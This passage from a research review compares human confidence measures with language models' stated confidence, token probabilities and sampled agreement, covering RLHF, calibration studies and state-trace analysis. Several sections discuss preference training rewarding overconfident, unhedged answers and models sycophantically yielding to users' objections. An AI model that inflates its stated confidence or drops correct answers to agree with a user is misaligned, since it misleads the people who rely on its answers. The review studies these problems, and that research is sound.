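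The partner changed how high people's confidence ratings were, but not how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.66 or 0.67 with either partner in both experiments. Pooling the ratings across partners would probably lower the AUROC, because a rating of 75% would mean different things with different partners.

### Competing for influence

Rivals have a reason to stand out from each other, unlike partners who share a reward and so have a reason to sound alike. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) had about 120 people compete with a simulated adviser for a simulated client. On each trial, the client first chose which adviser to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The proportion of black squares was the probability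 that a coin was in a black urn instead of a white one. The advisers then told the client where they thought the coin was, using a ten-step scale from certainly black to certainly white.

People's advice was more confident than the squares justified, by 1.56 standard deviations. Some people may have misjudged the squares or the scale rather than trying to win over the client, and the study can't separate these explanations because nobody did the task without a client. Comparing trials gives better evidence of strategy, because people exaggerated more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had chosen them. This effect was only 0.28 standard deviations, though, and about a third of people tended to do the opposite. Exaggeration was greatest when someone had recently given better advice than the rival and was still being ignored. Hertz and colleagues found the same pattern when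 real people played all three roles.

Hertz's team measured only what people told the client. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, asked whether a reason to persuade others also changes what people privately believe. In their main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test. Half then learned they could earn €15 by convincing others face to face that they had done well. Before any meeting, everyone privately stated how likely they were to be in the top two of their group of four. The researchers rewarded honest answers using a form of matching probabilities.

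People who expected to persuade someone gave an average of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. The effect was small (0.23 standard deviations, p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant at the 5% level without one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group. A second experiment with 400 people is more convincing, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (a difference of 0.32 standard deviations, p = 0.006).

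This private confidence also helped people persuade others. Before the meetings, the researchers gave each contestant a signal about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some people became more confident by chance. Each extra point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of that person's chances by about 0.32 points. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others. When participants could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news.

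So replacing a public rating with a private bet removes the incentive to misreport, but it won't undo a change in what the person believes. But these two studies are about overall test performance, and people may find it harder to deceive themselves about whether dots moved left. Response time isn't necessarily private. Patel's viewers could judge confidence from how fast someone moved, so a person who wants to look sure has a reason to answer quickly. The safest approach is to take the measurement before the person knows who the audience is, as Bang's team did for the choice.

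### What preference training rewards

Human judgements during training influence how a language model expresses confidence. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

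*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) offered an early explanation for overconfident models. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favoured high-confidence answers whether or not they were correct, which trains a language model to be overconfident.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes tests in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. In such tests, "It's Canberra" would tend to score higher than both "It's definitely Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra". Training on these scores would mainly remove expressions of doubt. Reward models also respond to other features of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time.

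Even a modest difference in the scores a reward model gives can change a language model's output considerably. In a standard idealisation of preference training, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If unhedged answers score g points more than hedged ones, their odds rise by a factor of $e^{g/\beta}$, whether or not the answers are right. With g/β = 1, a model that left out the hedge 60% of the time would do so 80% of the time after training.

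*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree get a higher average reward than answers that don't. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration tested.

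The same arithmetic can distort token probabilities. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer higher by the same margin as before, whether or not it is correct, its probability rises to 86% while accuracy stays at 70%. That answer will also appear in 86% of repeated samples. Both measures then overstate accuracy by 16 points, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

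### Does training raise stated confidence?

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites several studies in which token probabilities were well calibrated before this kind of training and less so afterwards. The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues that RLHF makes a model's wording more overconfident, but it also cites a 2023 finding that the numbers models gave became better calibrated after RLHF, while their token probabilities became less well calibrated. Both can be true, because a model can drop "I think" from its ordinary answers and still give a lower number when asked for one.

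*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation in models' stated confidence to a small set of internal components that had the same effect on the stated number whether the answer was right or wrong. Intervening on only ten of them greatly improved calibration. But all the models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether that training created the components. The paper proposes comparing versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, which would be a much better test.

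Training can also make stated confidence more accurate. In one version of *LoVeC* (2025), a model writes a long answer, a fact-checker scores its statements, and the researchers train the model to prefer confidence ratings that match those scores, so the reward doesn't depend on how sure the answer sounds.

### When the user pushes back

A user's objection puts pressure on a model during a conversation. The objection can be evidence, and it should matter more when the model is unsure, so changing an answer in response isn't always sycophantic. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separated cases where models were certain of their first answer from cases where they weren't. Models gave in more often when uncertain, by an average of 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the dataset. The difference was about 16 points for GPT-5.4 on business and economics questions, and 70 points for Llama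 3.3 70B on economics. Models also abandoned some answers they had been certain of, which is harder to justify because uncertainty can't explain the change.

These are changes of answer, but a model's confidence can change even when its answer doesn't. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for a probability with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, and compares the change with what Bayes' rule would justify. *Pander Score* (2026) describes another test, PARROT, which measures how much token probabilities change when the prompt claims that an authority favours some answer. *Pander Score* also warns that the probability a model states on request may not match the confidence it expresses in ordinary conversation.

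BASIL measures stated probabilities and PARROT measures token probabilities, so neither can show which moves more under the same pressure. To find out, researchers would have to record stated probabilities, token probabilities and repeated samples for the same answers, before and after the same objection. Token probabilities may not hold steady, since Gemma's shifted more than was warranted when an adviser disagreed.

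Such an experiment would come fairly close to Bang's design, because researchers can record all of a model's signals before the objection arrives.

Researchers can measure a person's confidence before an audience appears, but a model that has been through preference training contains no such earlier record. The training adjusts the weights that produce the model's token probabilities, sampled answers, stated confidence and activations, so it may have changed any of them. A gap between two of these signals therefore doesn't mean that one is the model's private estimate and the other is a performance for the user. The closest equivalent to the earlier human measurement is to run the same questions on a version of the model saved before preference training. That comparison is imperfect because the earlier version may need a different prompt, which can itself change token probabilities.

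## When does a disagreement show that there are two signals?

Two measures of confidence can disagree because each is a noisy or distorted reading of the same quantity. Researchers have to rule this out before they conclude that a person or a model has two kinds of confidence.

### Above chance on one measure but not the other

In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters, then showed a second number and asked people whether it was larger or smaller than 5. People answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers called for the same answer, an effect called priming. Other participants tried to detect the hidden number or tell it from random letters, and did not do significantly better than chance. Dehaene's team concluded that the brain had processed the number's meaning unconsciously.

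Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, use the weights of newborn babies to explain why two measures can disagree without there being two signals. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, so someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight is right about 55% of the time, which looks close to chance. But the average weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys differ by almost ten standard errors, which looks like a very clear effect. Both results come from the same weights. They look different because the 55% reflects how well a single weight predicts a baby's sex, while the number of standard errors reflects how precisely we know the two averages and grows as more babies are weighed.

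The original experiment also collected far less data in its two tests of the hidden number than in its priming test. Six people did 96 trials each in one test of the hidden number and seven did 112 each in the other, while 12 people did 512 each in the priming test.

Meyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people, who each did 256 trials per task. To put both tasks on one scale, they used response times to guess whether the two numbers called for the same answer. They guessed "same" whenever a response was faster than that person's median. These guesses were right 54.9% of the time, with a d′ of 0.25. People's own answers about the hidden number were also right 54.9% of the time, with a d′ of 0.26, now clearly above chance. When the researchers kept only seven people and 112 trials from each, the d′ for the hidden number was 0.31 but no longer significantly above chance.

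*Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result with 18 people. Sensitivity was 0.27 for priming and 0.23 for direct answers, with no reliable difference between them. When the researchers made the hidden number easier to see, direct answers became the more sensitive measure.

Meyen's team also reanalysed 44 comparisons in which 15 influential studies had claimed better performance on the indirect measure. They found a significant advantage in only eight, although they chose assumptions that favoured finding one. Unconscious priming may still exist, and they cite an experiment with coloured stimuli that passes their test.

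People comparing a model's signals can make the same mistake. On 200 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.59 is significantly above chance and one of 0.56 is not. But they differ by only 0.03, less than one standard error. Scoring both signals on the same answers and testing the difference avoids this mistake.

### How noise limits a correlation

A low correlation between two signals may also reflect noise. A measure's reliability is how well it correlates with itself when researchers repeat it under equivalent conditions. If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation we should expect to see is

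$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}.$$

Two measures of the same quantity have a true correlation of 1, but if their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, their observed correlation should be about √0.3 ≈ 0.55. This limit also applies to human studies. Rahnev found a reliability of 0.42 for M-ratio across days, so M-ratios from two tasks should correlate at no more than about 0.42, even if both tasks use the same ability.

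In the abstention study, stated and token-probability confidence correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4. If each measure had a reliability of 0.4, they would correlate at 0.4 even if both measured the same quantity. If each had a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.4 would imply a true correlation of only 0.44, and the two signals would be mostly different. We can't tell which case holds without measuring the reliabilities.

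We can estimate reliability by keeping the answer fixed, rewording the request for confidence in several ways and seeing how well the resulting scores correlate. Repeating the same prompt doesn't work, because a model that always picks the most probable token will give the same number every time, for an apparent reliability of 1. Averaging each measure over five rewordings then helps test whether both measures reflect the same quantity. If both reliabilities were 0.4 and there was only one quantity, the correlation between the averages should rise from 0.4 to about 0.77. If both reliabilities were 0.9, it would rise only to 0.43.

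Kim and Kang report one reason to expect low reliability. They gave models two correct forms of the same trivia answer, such as two accepted spellings, and asked how likely each was to be right. On average, the models stated 11 points more confidence in the dataset's standard form than in the first alternative on its list. Across all their datasets, the models stated only 6 points more confidence in the standard form than in a plausible wrong answer. On the trivia questions, they stated 2 points less confidence in the alternative form than in the wrong answer.

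The formula also has limits. If both signals come from the same prompt, its wording may push them up or down together and inflate the correlation. The correlation also measures only how closely the signals follow a straight line, so two perfectly reliable measures of one quantity can correlate below 1 if the relationship between them is curved.

### One signal that disagrees with itself

Token probability is even more sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, school science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and four subjects from the general knowledge test MMLU. All the answers came from one prompt that asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The table shows how the token probability of these answers changed with the text before them, averaged over the 20 combinations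 of model and dataset.

| Text before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, ending in "Answer:" | 15% | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question, with "Answer:" starting the model's reply | 19% | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| A request for a short guess, with "Answer:" starting the reply | 56% | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" starting the reply | 73% | 0.757 | 0.702 |

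The researchers kept stated confidence fixed, and it beats token probability in the first two rows but loses to it in the last two. The measures in the top and bottom rows are both the same models' token probabilities for the same words, yet they also look like a dissociation, since one is close to chance and the other is well above it.

Going from the top row to the bottom one also changed which signal had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations, and all eight changes were larger than statistical noise. Token probability was too low in 18 combinations in the top row and too high in all 20 in the bottom row. It was usually better calibrated in the bottom row when the model was right more than half the time, and never when it was right less than half the time.

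How answers are marked also matters. In the 15 combinations without the misconceptions dataset, requiring an exact match with a listed answer cut accuracy from 49% to 39%. The same requirement changed the gap in calibration error between the two signals by 0.181 in the top row, but by only 0.005 in the bottom row.

The prompt had at least as large an effect in four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. Its effect was smaller in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. When models chose between lettered options, the same signal always had the better AUROC, so multiple-choice comparisons like those in the abstention study are probably safer.

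Stated confidence and token-probability confidence should count as two signals only if they differ from each other by more than token-probability confidence varies across prompts. By that standard, the bare question is a poor basis for comparison. Going from the top row to the bottom row changed the AUROC gap between the signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of the gap in the top row (0.145). Between the last two rows, the gap changed by only 0.050 on average, and no reversal could be clearly distinguished from noise. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by using prompts that ask for the same kind of answer, but published studies often don't. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies, and 11 of them stated the prompt fully. Of these 11, six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and five used one that did.

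### State-trace analysis

In 1979, the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced state-trace analysis, which doesn't require a straight-line relationship or a common scale. Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, recommend it for testing whether one underlying process can explain a set of results. The researcher measures both signals under several conditions and plots one against the other, with one point per condition. If a single variable determines both signals, and neither signal falls as that variable rises, all the points must lie on one rising curve, which need not be straight. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* describes the plot as a generalisation of the ROC curve.

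In a hypothetical experiment, two models answer questions at three levels of difficulty, with either a plain prompt or one that calls the model an expert. The two models happen to have the same token-probability confidence.

| Questions and prompt | Token-probability confidence, both models | Stated confidence, model A | Stated confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, plain | 40% | 70% | 70% |
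| Hard, expert | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Medium, plain | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Medium, expert | 70% | 93% | 92% |
| Easy, plain | 80% | 95% | 86% |
| Easy, expert | 90% | 96% | 97% |

Model A passes, because its stated confidence rises at every step down the table. On the easy questions, the expert prompt raises token probability by 10 points but stated confidence by only 1. A single curve that flattens near the top explains this gap, since stated confidence has little room left to rise, but the gap could look like a dissociation to someone who saw only the easy questions.

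No single variable that pushes both signals the same way can explain Model B's results. From the second row to the third, its token probability rises from 50% to 60% while its stated confidence falls from 85% to 78%. The expert prompt seems to add something extra to stated confidence. An ordinary search for dissociations would miss this, because the expert prompt raises both signals at every level of difficulty.

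*Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* points out that a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring two variables. It also notes that many dissociations psychologists have used as evidence for several processes disappear under state-trace analysis.

A point can fall off the curve by chance, so the test needs precise data and, ideally, a replication. In *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010) reanalysed an experiment in which people learned categories while also holding something in memory. The plot seemed to require two variables, but three modified replications found evidence of only one. Finding a single curve doesn't rule out a second variable, because two variables that rise and fall together in every condition also produce a single curve.

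The test also does not work for a signal that rises and then falls as confidence grows. Response time can do this, because people may answer quickly both when they know the answer and when they have no idea.

In both people and language models, even a clear failure shows only that there are two variables, which may belong to one mechanism. Easier stimuli make people faster and more confident, but Desender's participants became faster and slightly less confident when told to hurry. These results don't fall on a single curve, yet a single accumulation process can explain them, with the quality of the evidence and the height of the bounds as the two variables. The paper *State-trace analysis* reports simulations in which changing the learning rate of a simple neural network was enough to produce more than one curve.

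### Opposite effects and targeted interventions

The strongest evidence for two signals is a change that raises one measure and lowers the other. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, explain why. Researchers who argue from a measure that stays at zero must assume it would have detected any relevant change, however small, and no noisy measure can do that. Opposite effects don't require this assumption, because noise can hide a real effect but won't consistently turn a rise into a fall.

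Their main example comes from priming with shapes or colours. Under some conditions, lengthening the delay between a hidden stimulus and the one that masks it makes people worse at identifying the hidden stimulus but increases that stimulus's effect on their response times. Such results are hard to find, partly because the effect of masking varies greatly from person to person. Logan and Crump's typists showed a similar reversal when the computer secretly altered their words. They slowed down after errors it had corrected, but reported the errors it had inserted.

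Opposite effects on calibration are much weaker evidence. One earlier study found that preference training improved the calibration of models' stated confidence but worsened that of their token probabilities. But the same pattern would appear if both signals rose equally, when one had been too low and the other about right. Researchers should instead check whether the signals themselves moved in opposite directions.

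An intervention that changes only one signal can also be good evidence that there are two, but showing that the other signal didn't change requires the same care as any other null result. State-trace analysis is one way to check this. Suppose easier questions raise stated confidence by 20 points and token probability by 25. If steering raises stated confidence by the same 20 points but token probability by only 1, with a margin of error of 3, a single variable can't explain both results.

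Where an intervention acts also affects what we can conclude from it. Steering Gemma at the line break after its answer changed its stated confidence, but it couldn't have changed the token probability of an answer already written. This shows that one signal can change without the other, but not that they have different sources. Bending the needle of a pressure gauge likewise changes the reading without changing the pressure, and it isn't evidence of a second pressure. Stronger evidence would come from one intervention that made only stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and another that made only token probability worse at it.

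## Which rules for preferring one measure carry over to language models?

Psychologists have developed rules for choosing between two measures that really differ, mostly in research on whether people can register something without being aware of it. Reingold and Merikle (1988), in *Using direct and indirect measures to study perception without awareness*, argued that a measure of awareness should pick up everything a person is aware of (exhaustiveness) and nothing else (exclusiveness). Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, ask for measures that are relevant, sensitive, immediate and reliable, building on a 1994 article by Shanks and St. John. By "reliable" they mean unaffected by influences such as a wish to please the experimenter, which is closer to exclusiveness than to statistical reliability. Shanks and Newell acknowledge in a reply that some critics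 questioned these criteria.

A rule carries over to language models if the reason for it applies to them too. Whether it applies can depend on whether a researcher wants to predict whether an answer is right, predict what the model will do, or estimate how strongly the model believes the answer.

### Confidence in the same thing

The rule of relevance is that a measure must concern the information that drove the behaviour. Newell and Shanks apply it to an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose between four identical products, such as pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they explained the choice by its quality and denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson saw this as a lack of insight. Newell and Shanks suggest that people looked from left to right and preferred each pair to the one before unless it seemed worse. They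 would then end up with the last pair, and "quality" would correctly describe how they chose, because position would have affected only the order in which they looked.

This rule applies to models too, but token probability often breaks it because a model can split its probability between several wordings of one answer. If a model gives 50% to "Canberra" and 45% to longer wordings of the same answer, its token-probability confidence is 50%, even though it puts 95% on the right city. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, or by using multiple-choice questions, where each answer has one label.

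Stated confidence can also break the rule, because a model's rating of whether it can solve a problem measures something different from its rating of a finished answer.

### Picking up everything, and nothing else

Exhaustiveness matters because a score at chance is evidence of ignorance only if the measure would have detected any knowledge that was there. No noisy measure is that sensitive. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) add, in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, that an exhaustive measure must also use every relevant cue.

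Preferring the more sensitive of two measures is still a good rule for predicting whether a model's answers are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared signals from Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The AUROC for correctness was 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.701 for a score based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. A probe of the last layer at the end of the answer reached 0.805. Probes at five other combinations of layer and position ranged from 0.619 to 0.837.

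The rule needs changing when the goal is to find out what the model itself believes. A probe is trained on marked answers and can pick up information that the model doesn't use, as happened at some positions when Gemma checked its answers. So the most sensitive probe predicts errors well, but its output isn't necessarily the model's own confidence.

In human research, too, Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*, warn against simply choosing the most sensitive awareness scale, because it may not be exclusive: it may count unconscious information as conscious. They recommend comparing scales only when there is no prior reason to think that one is less exclusive than the other.

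The rule that a measure should reflect only conscious information can't be applied to models in its original form, because researchers have no agreed way to separate a model's conscious information from its unconscious information. They can still ask whether a confidence signal reflects things other than the answer, such as the topic or the user's tone, but a signal that does may still predict correctness. For example, if a model is bad at chemistry and states lower confidence on all chemistry questions, those ratings help predict its errors, even though they reflect the subject and not the particular answer.

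Purity matters when measuring how strongly a model believes a particular answer. One test is to keep the question, replace the answer with a plausible wrong one, and see whether confidence falls. In Kim and Kang's models, stated confidence was only 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so much of it reflected the question rather than the answer.

### Moving the criterion

Charles Eriksen argued in 1960 that reports of awareness might reflect only how much evidence people require before they say "I saw it". The blindsight debate is partly about that possibility. The resulting rule is to prefer measures that stay the same when people require more or less evidence.

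The reason applies to models at least as strongly, because a single sentence in the prompt can shift their criterion. GPT-4o abstained about half as often when Kumaran removed a warning to be careful. AUROC avoids this problem in principle. Jimenez and colleagues also describe the advantages of asking people which of two decisions is more likely to be right. Experimenters randomise the order, so a habit of choosing the first option doesn't shift the results in any one direction. Researchers could control for the same habit in a model by showing it each pair of answers in both orders.

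But the rule doesn't help predict what a model will do. Whether a model abstains depends on its criterion as well as its confidence, so a measure that ignores the criterion leaves out part of the cause.

### Rewards for honest reports

In human experiments, matching probabilities give people a reason to report their confidence honestly, without the distortion that loss aversion causes in ordinary bets. The method works only if the person wants the prize.

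A model receives no reward when a prompt promises it points, but the promise can work as an instruction about how cautious to be. In one experiment, GPT-5 required more evidence for an answer that the prompt called risky. In RiskEval, though, much higher penalties for errors hardly changed the models' stated confidence or how often they abstained. Neither experiment shows that a promised reward makes a model's stated confidence more truthful.

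Rewards during training are different, because they change the model's weights. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train models with a version of the Brier score. Suppose a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time. If it states s, its average penalty is

$$0.7(1-s)^2+0.3s^2.$$

That is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.27 for stating 95%. Honesty is the best policy, which is what makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A model has a probability of writing each number from 0 to 100, so Li and colleagues average the penalty over those probabilities:

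$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of writing i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions that typically require several steps of reasoning, then tested the models on new questions of that kind and on four other datasets. The table gives the averages over all five test sets.

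| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The improvement is large for two of the models, but the proof doesn't guarantee it on new material. Qwen's calibration error on school mathematics stayed at 0.13. A model can also get a good confidence score without giving good answers, since it isn't penalized for a wrong answer if it states 0% confidence in it.

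The incentive rule applies to language models only in modified form. Researchers should look at what training rewarded and give little weight to rewards promised in the prompt.

### Asking at once

Newell and Shanks want researchers to measure awareness during the behaviour, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. Otherwise, people may forget something they were aware of at the time, and the researcher will conclude that they were never aware of it.

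A pause has no such effect on a language model. If the question and answer are still in its input, it will process the same text after a week as after a second. Text added in between can change the model's confidence, whether that text is an objection from the user or the model's own answer, as in the experiments that showed or hid Gemma's first choice. The rule therefore needs to refer to position in the text instead of time, and researchers should compare signals taken from the same point in the same conversation.

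### The signal that guides action

Some psychologists have treated control over behaviour as the mark of awareness. In an exclusion task, people see a word very briefly, then get its first three letters and must complete them with any *other* word. If the word was "market", "march" is an acceptable answer. These psychologists reason that people who consciously saw the word will avoid it, so anyone who writes it must have registered it unconsciously.

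Sandberg and colleagues tested that reasoning with 16 people, who completed the letters and then rated how clearly they had seen the word. When no word had appeared, people wrote the computer's chosen word 12% of the time by chance. When a word had appeared, they wrote it more often than that if they reported either no experience of it or a weak glimpse. They wrote it less often than chance only if they reported an almost clear or clear experience. People therefore reported glimpses that didn't help them avoid the word.

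The visibility scale was more sensitive, but the exclusion task better indicated what people could act on. These results may conflict less than they seem to. The instructions defined a weak glimpse as one in which people couldn't specify what they had seen, and people can't deliberately avoid a word they haven't identified. Those who reported a weak glimpse may have been aware of a flash but not of the word, in which case the two measures concerned different things.

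Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, yet it improved predictions of whether the model would abstain by more than token probability did. Kumaran scored signals on both correctness and abstention because the signal that best tracks correctness isn't always the one most closely connected with what the model does.

*Better tests of consciousness are needed*, a reply to Newell and Shanks, argues that people may know about a factor that influences their decisions without that knowledge playing a causal role when they decide. Psychologists find this hard to check, but researchers can alter a model's activations and see whether its decision changes. The rule that favours signals with control over behaviour therefore carries over to language models, and it is easier to apply to them than to people. The rule favours a signal only for the behaviour that researchers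 tested, because a signal that controls whether a model abstains may not control how often it hedges or looks something up.

### Does a model know its own mind best?

People usually have some authority about their own minds. If someone says they are unsure, we need a good reason to tell them they're wrong. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* defends a cautious version of this view, that reports are sometimes the best evidence of what people experience.

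Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing that authority by comparing people's explanations of their own behaviour with those of observers who see only the situation. If the observers do as well, there is no need to assume that people have privileged knowledge. They thought people usually failed this test. Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people did predict their own responses better than observers could. Even so, the limits of introspection led many researchers to reject reports and use forced choices instead. *How Can We Measure Awareness?* (2015) objects that forced choices also depend on a debatable assumption, that direct and indirect ways of assessing what someone knows can be clearly distinguished.

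Li and colleagues ran something close to Nisbett and Wilson's test on a model. They trained a small Llama model to judge GPT-4o's answers and compared its ratings with GPT-4o's own. The Llama model did better on average, with an AUROC of 0.628 against 0.595 and a calibration error of 0.097 against 0.164. One of the five datasets accounted for about three quarters of the AUROC advantage. The comparison was also uneven, because only the Llama model had been trained on marked answers. A fairer experiment would train both models on the same marked answers, or train neither.

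Even without that experiment, authority fails as a default rule for models. People deserve deference partly because nobody else can observe what their reports draw on. With an open-weight model, researchers can record every activation that contributes to its stated confidence, although they may not know how to interpret what they record. Training can also change how confident a model sounds without making it better at judging its answers. Like any other signal, stated confidence deserves weight when it has a good record on similar questions.

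### When agreement counts as evidence

A high thermometer reading and a flushed face together give us more reason to believe that a patient has a fever than either does alone, because the two are unlikely to mislead us for the same reason.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and high sampled agreement is twice as common for right answers as for wrong ones. High agreement then doubles the odds that an answer is right from 1.5 to 3, which raises the chance from 60% to 75%. If high stated confidence is also twice as common for right answers, and the two measures' errors are independent, high values on both raise the chance to 86%. But if the model has learned to state whatever its sampled agreement would be, the stated number adds no information, and the chance stays at 75%.

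According to Li and colleagues, a method called SaySelf trains models to state confidence that matches the consistency of many sampled answers. After such training, a match between stated confidence and consistency mainly shows that the training worked.

Cacioli tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of correct ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to give its most common answer together with that target. Following his preregistered plan, he left out the 893 questions on which the most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model errors. This removed nearly all the low targets. On new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which met his plan's criterion for stopping.

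Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%. Its accuracy also fell, from 57% to 50%, so the training changed its answers as well as its confidence. Cacioli treats the result as exploratory because he changed the plan after seeing the failure, and he used only one model and one training run.

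The targets count *correct* samples, not matching ones, although he describes the method as distilling the model's self-consistency. If the model gives the same wrong name ten times, its sampled agreement is 100% but its target is 5%. He therefore needed the answer key, and the model learned to predict its accuracy instead of its agreement. For the same reason, his reported AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal doesn't measure how well plain agreement works.

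This difference affects what agreement between measures can show after training. ConfTuner and Cacioli's method both train stated confidence against the answer key, not directly against how often sampled answers agree, so a later match between those two signals can still add some support. A match between stated confidence and a probe is less convincing if both were trained on the same marked answers, because they may rely on the same shortcut, such as recognising topics on which the model does badly.

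Some signals depend on each other even without special training. A model draws its samples from its token probabilities, and every signal comes from the same weights, so one false belief can raise them all. Agreement between a model's signals therefore counts as evidence only to the extent that researchers can show the errors have different causes.

### Resampling, resetting and intervening

Researchers can do three things with a model that they can't do with a person, and each makes some of the rules easier to apply.

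Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and measure how often it abstains. A model that abstains in 52 of 100 runs is close to its criterion, while one that abstains in all 100 may be far from it, even though a single abstention from each would look the same.

Researchers can also take different measurements from the same point in a conversation with a model. They can ask for a confidence rating in one copy of the conversation and offer abstention in another, so neither response influences the other. In people, one measurement can affect the next. Jimenez and colleagues describe a study by Wierzchoń and colleagues in which visibility ratings were the most exhaustive of four scales, but only when people gave them after identifying the image. When people gave the ratings first, confidence ratings were more exhaustive. Each copy of a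 conversation still needs its own prompt, and the wording of that prompt can affect the response.

Researchers can change a model's activations to test what causes its behaviour. These tests can mislead if the change produces patterns of activation that no ordinary question would, because the model may then be responding to something that doesn't normally affect its behaviour.

### One answer, four signals

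Imagine that someone asks a model who designed an obscure bridge. The model gives a name that is seven tokens long.

- The average probability of those tokens (the exponential of their average log-probability) is 0.92.
- Of 20 sampled answers, 11 give the same name, so sampled agreement is 55%.
- When asked, the model states 95% confidence.
- A separate prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, takes away 3 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. The model abstains.

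Part of the conflict, the gap of 37 points, came from averaging over tokens. A seven-token name with an average token probability of 0.92 has a total probability of about $0.92^7\approx 0.56$. If the samples came from the same prompt at a temperature of 1, the model should produce that exact name about 56% of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

The stated 95% still conflicts with the other signals. At 95% confidence, answering would score 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 points on average, so the model should have answered. At 55%, answering would score −0.8 points on average, so abstaining was right. The table shows which signal each rule would lead us to prefer.

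| Rule | To predict whether the name is right | To predict whether the model will abstain again | To attribute a degree of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Stated confidence or sampled agreement | Abstention | Stated confidence |
| Sensitivity | Whichever has the best AUROC on similar questions | Whichever best predicted past abstentions | No preference |
| Exclusiveness | No preference | No preference | Whichever falls most when a wrong name replaces the answer |
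| Robustness to criterion shifts | Sampled agreement | Abstention, since it includes the criterion | Sampled agreement |
| Incentives | Stated confidence, if training rewarded accuracy | No preference | Stated confidence, if training rewarded accuracy |
| Immediacy | No preference if all start from the same text | No preference if all start from the same text | No preference if all start from the same text |
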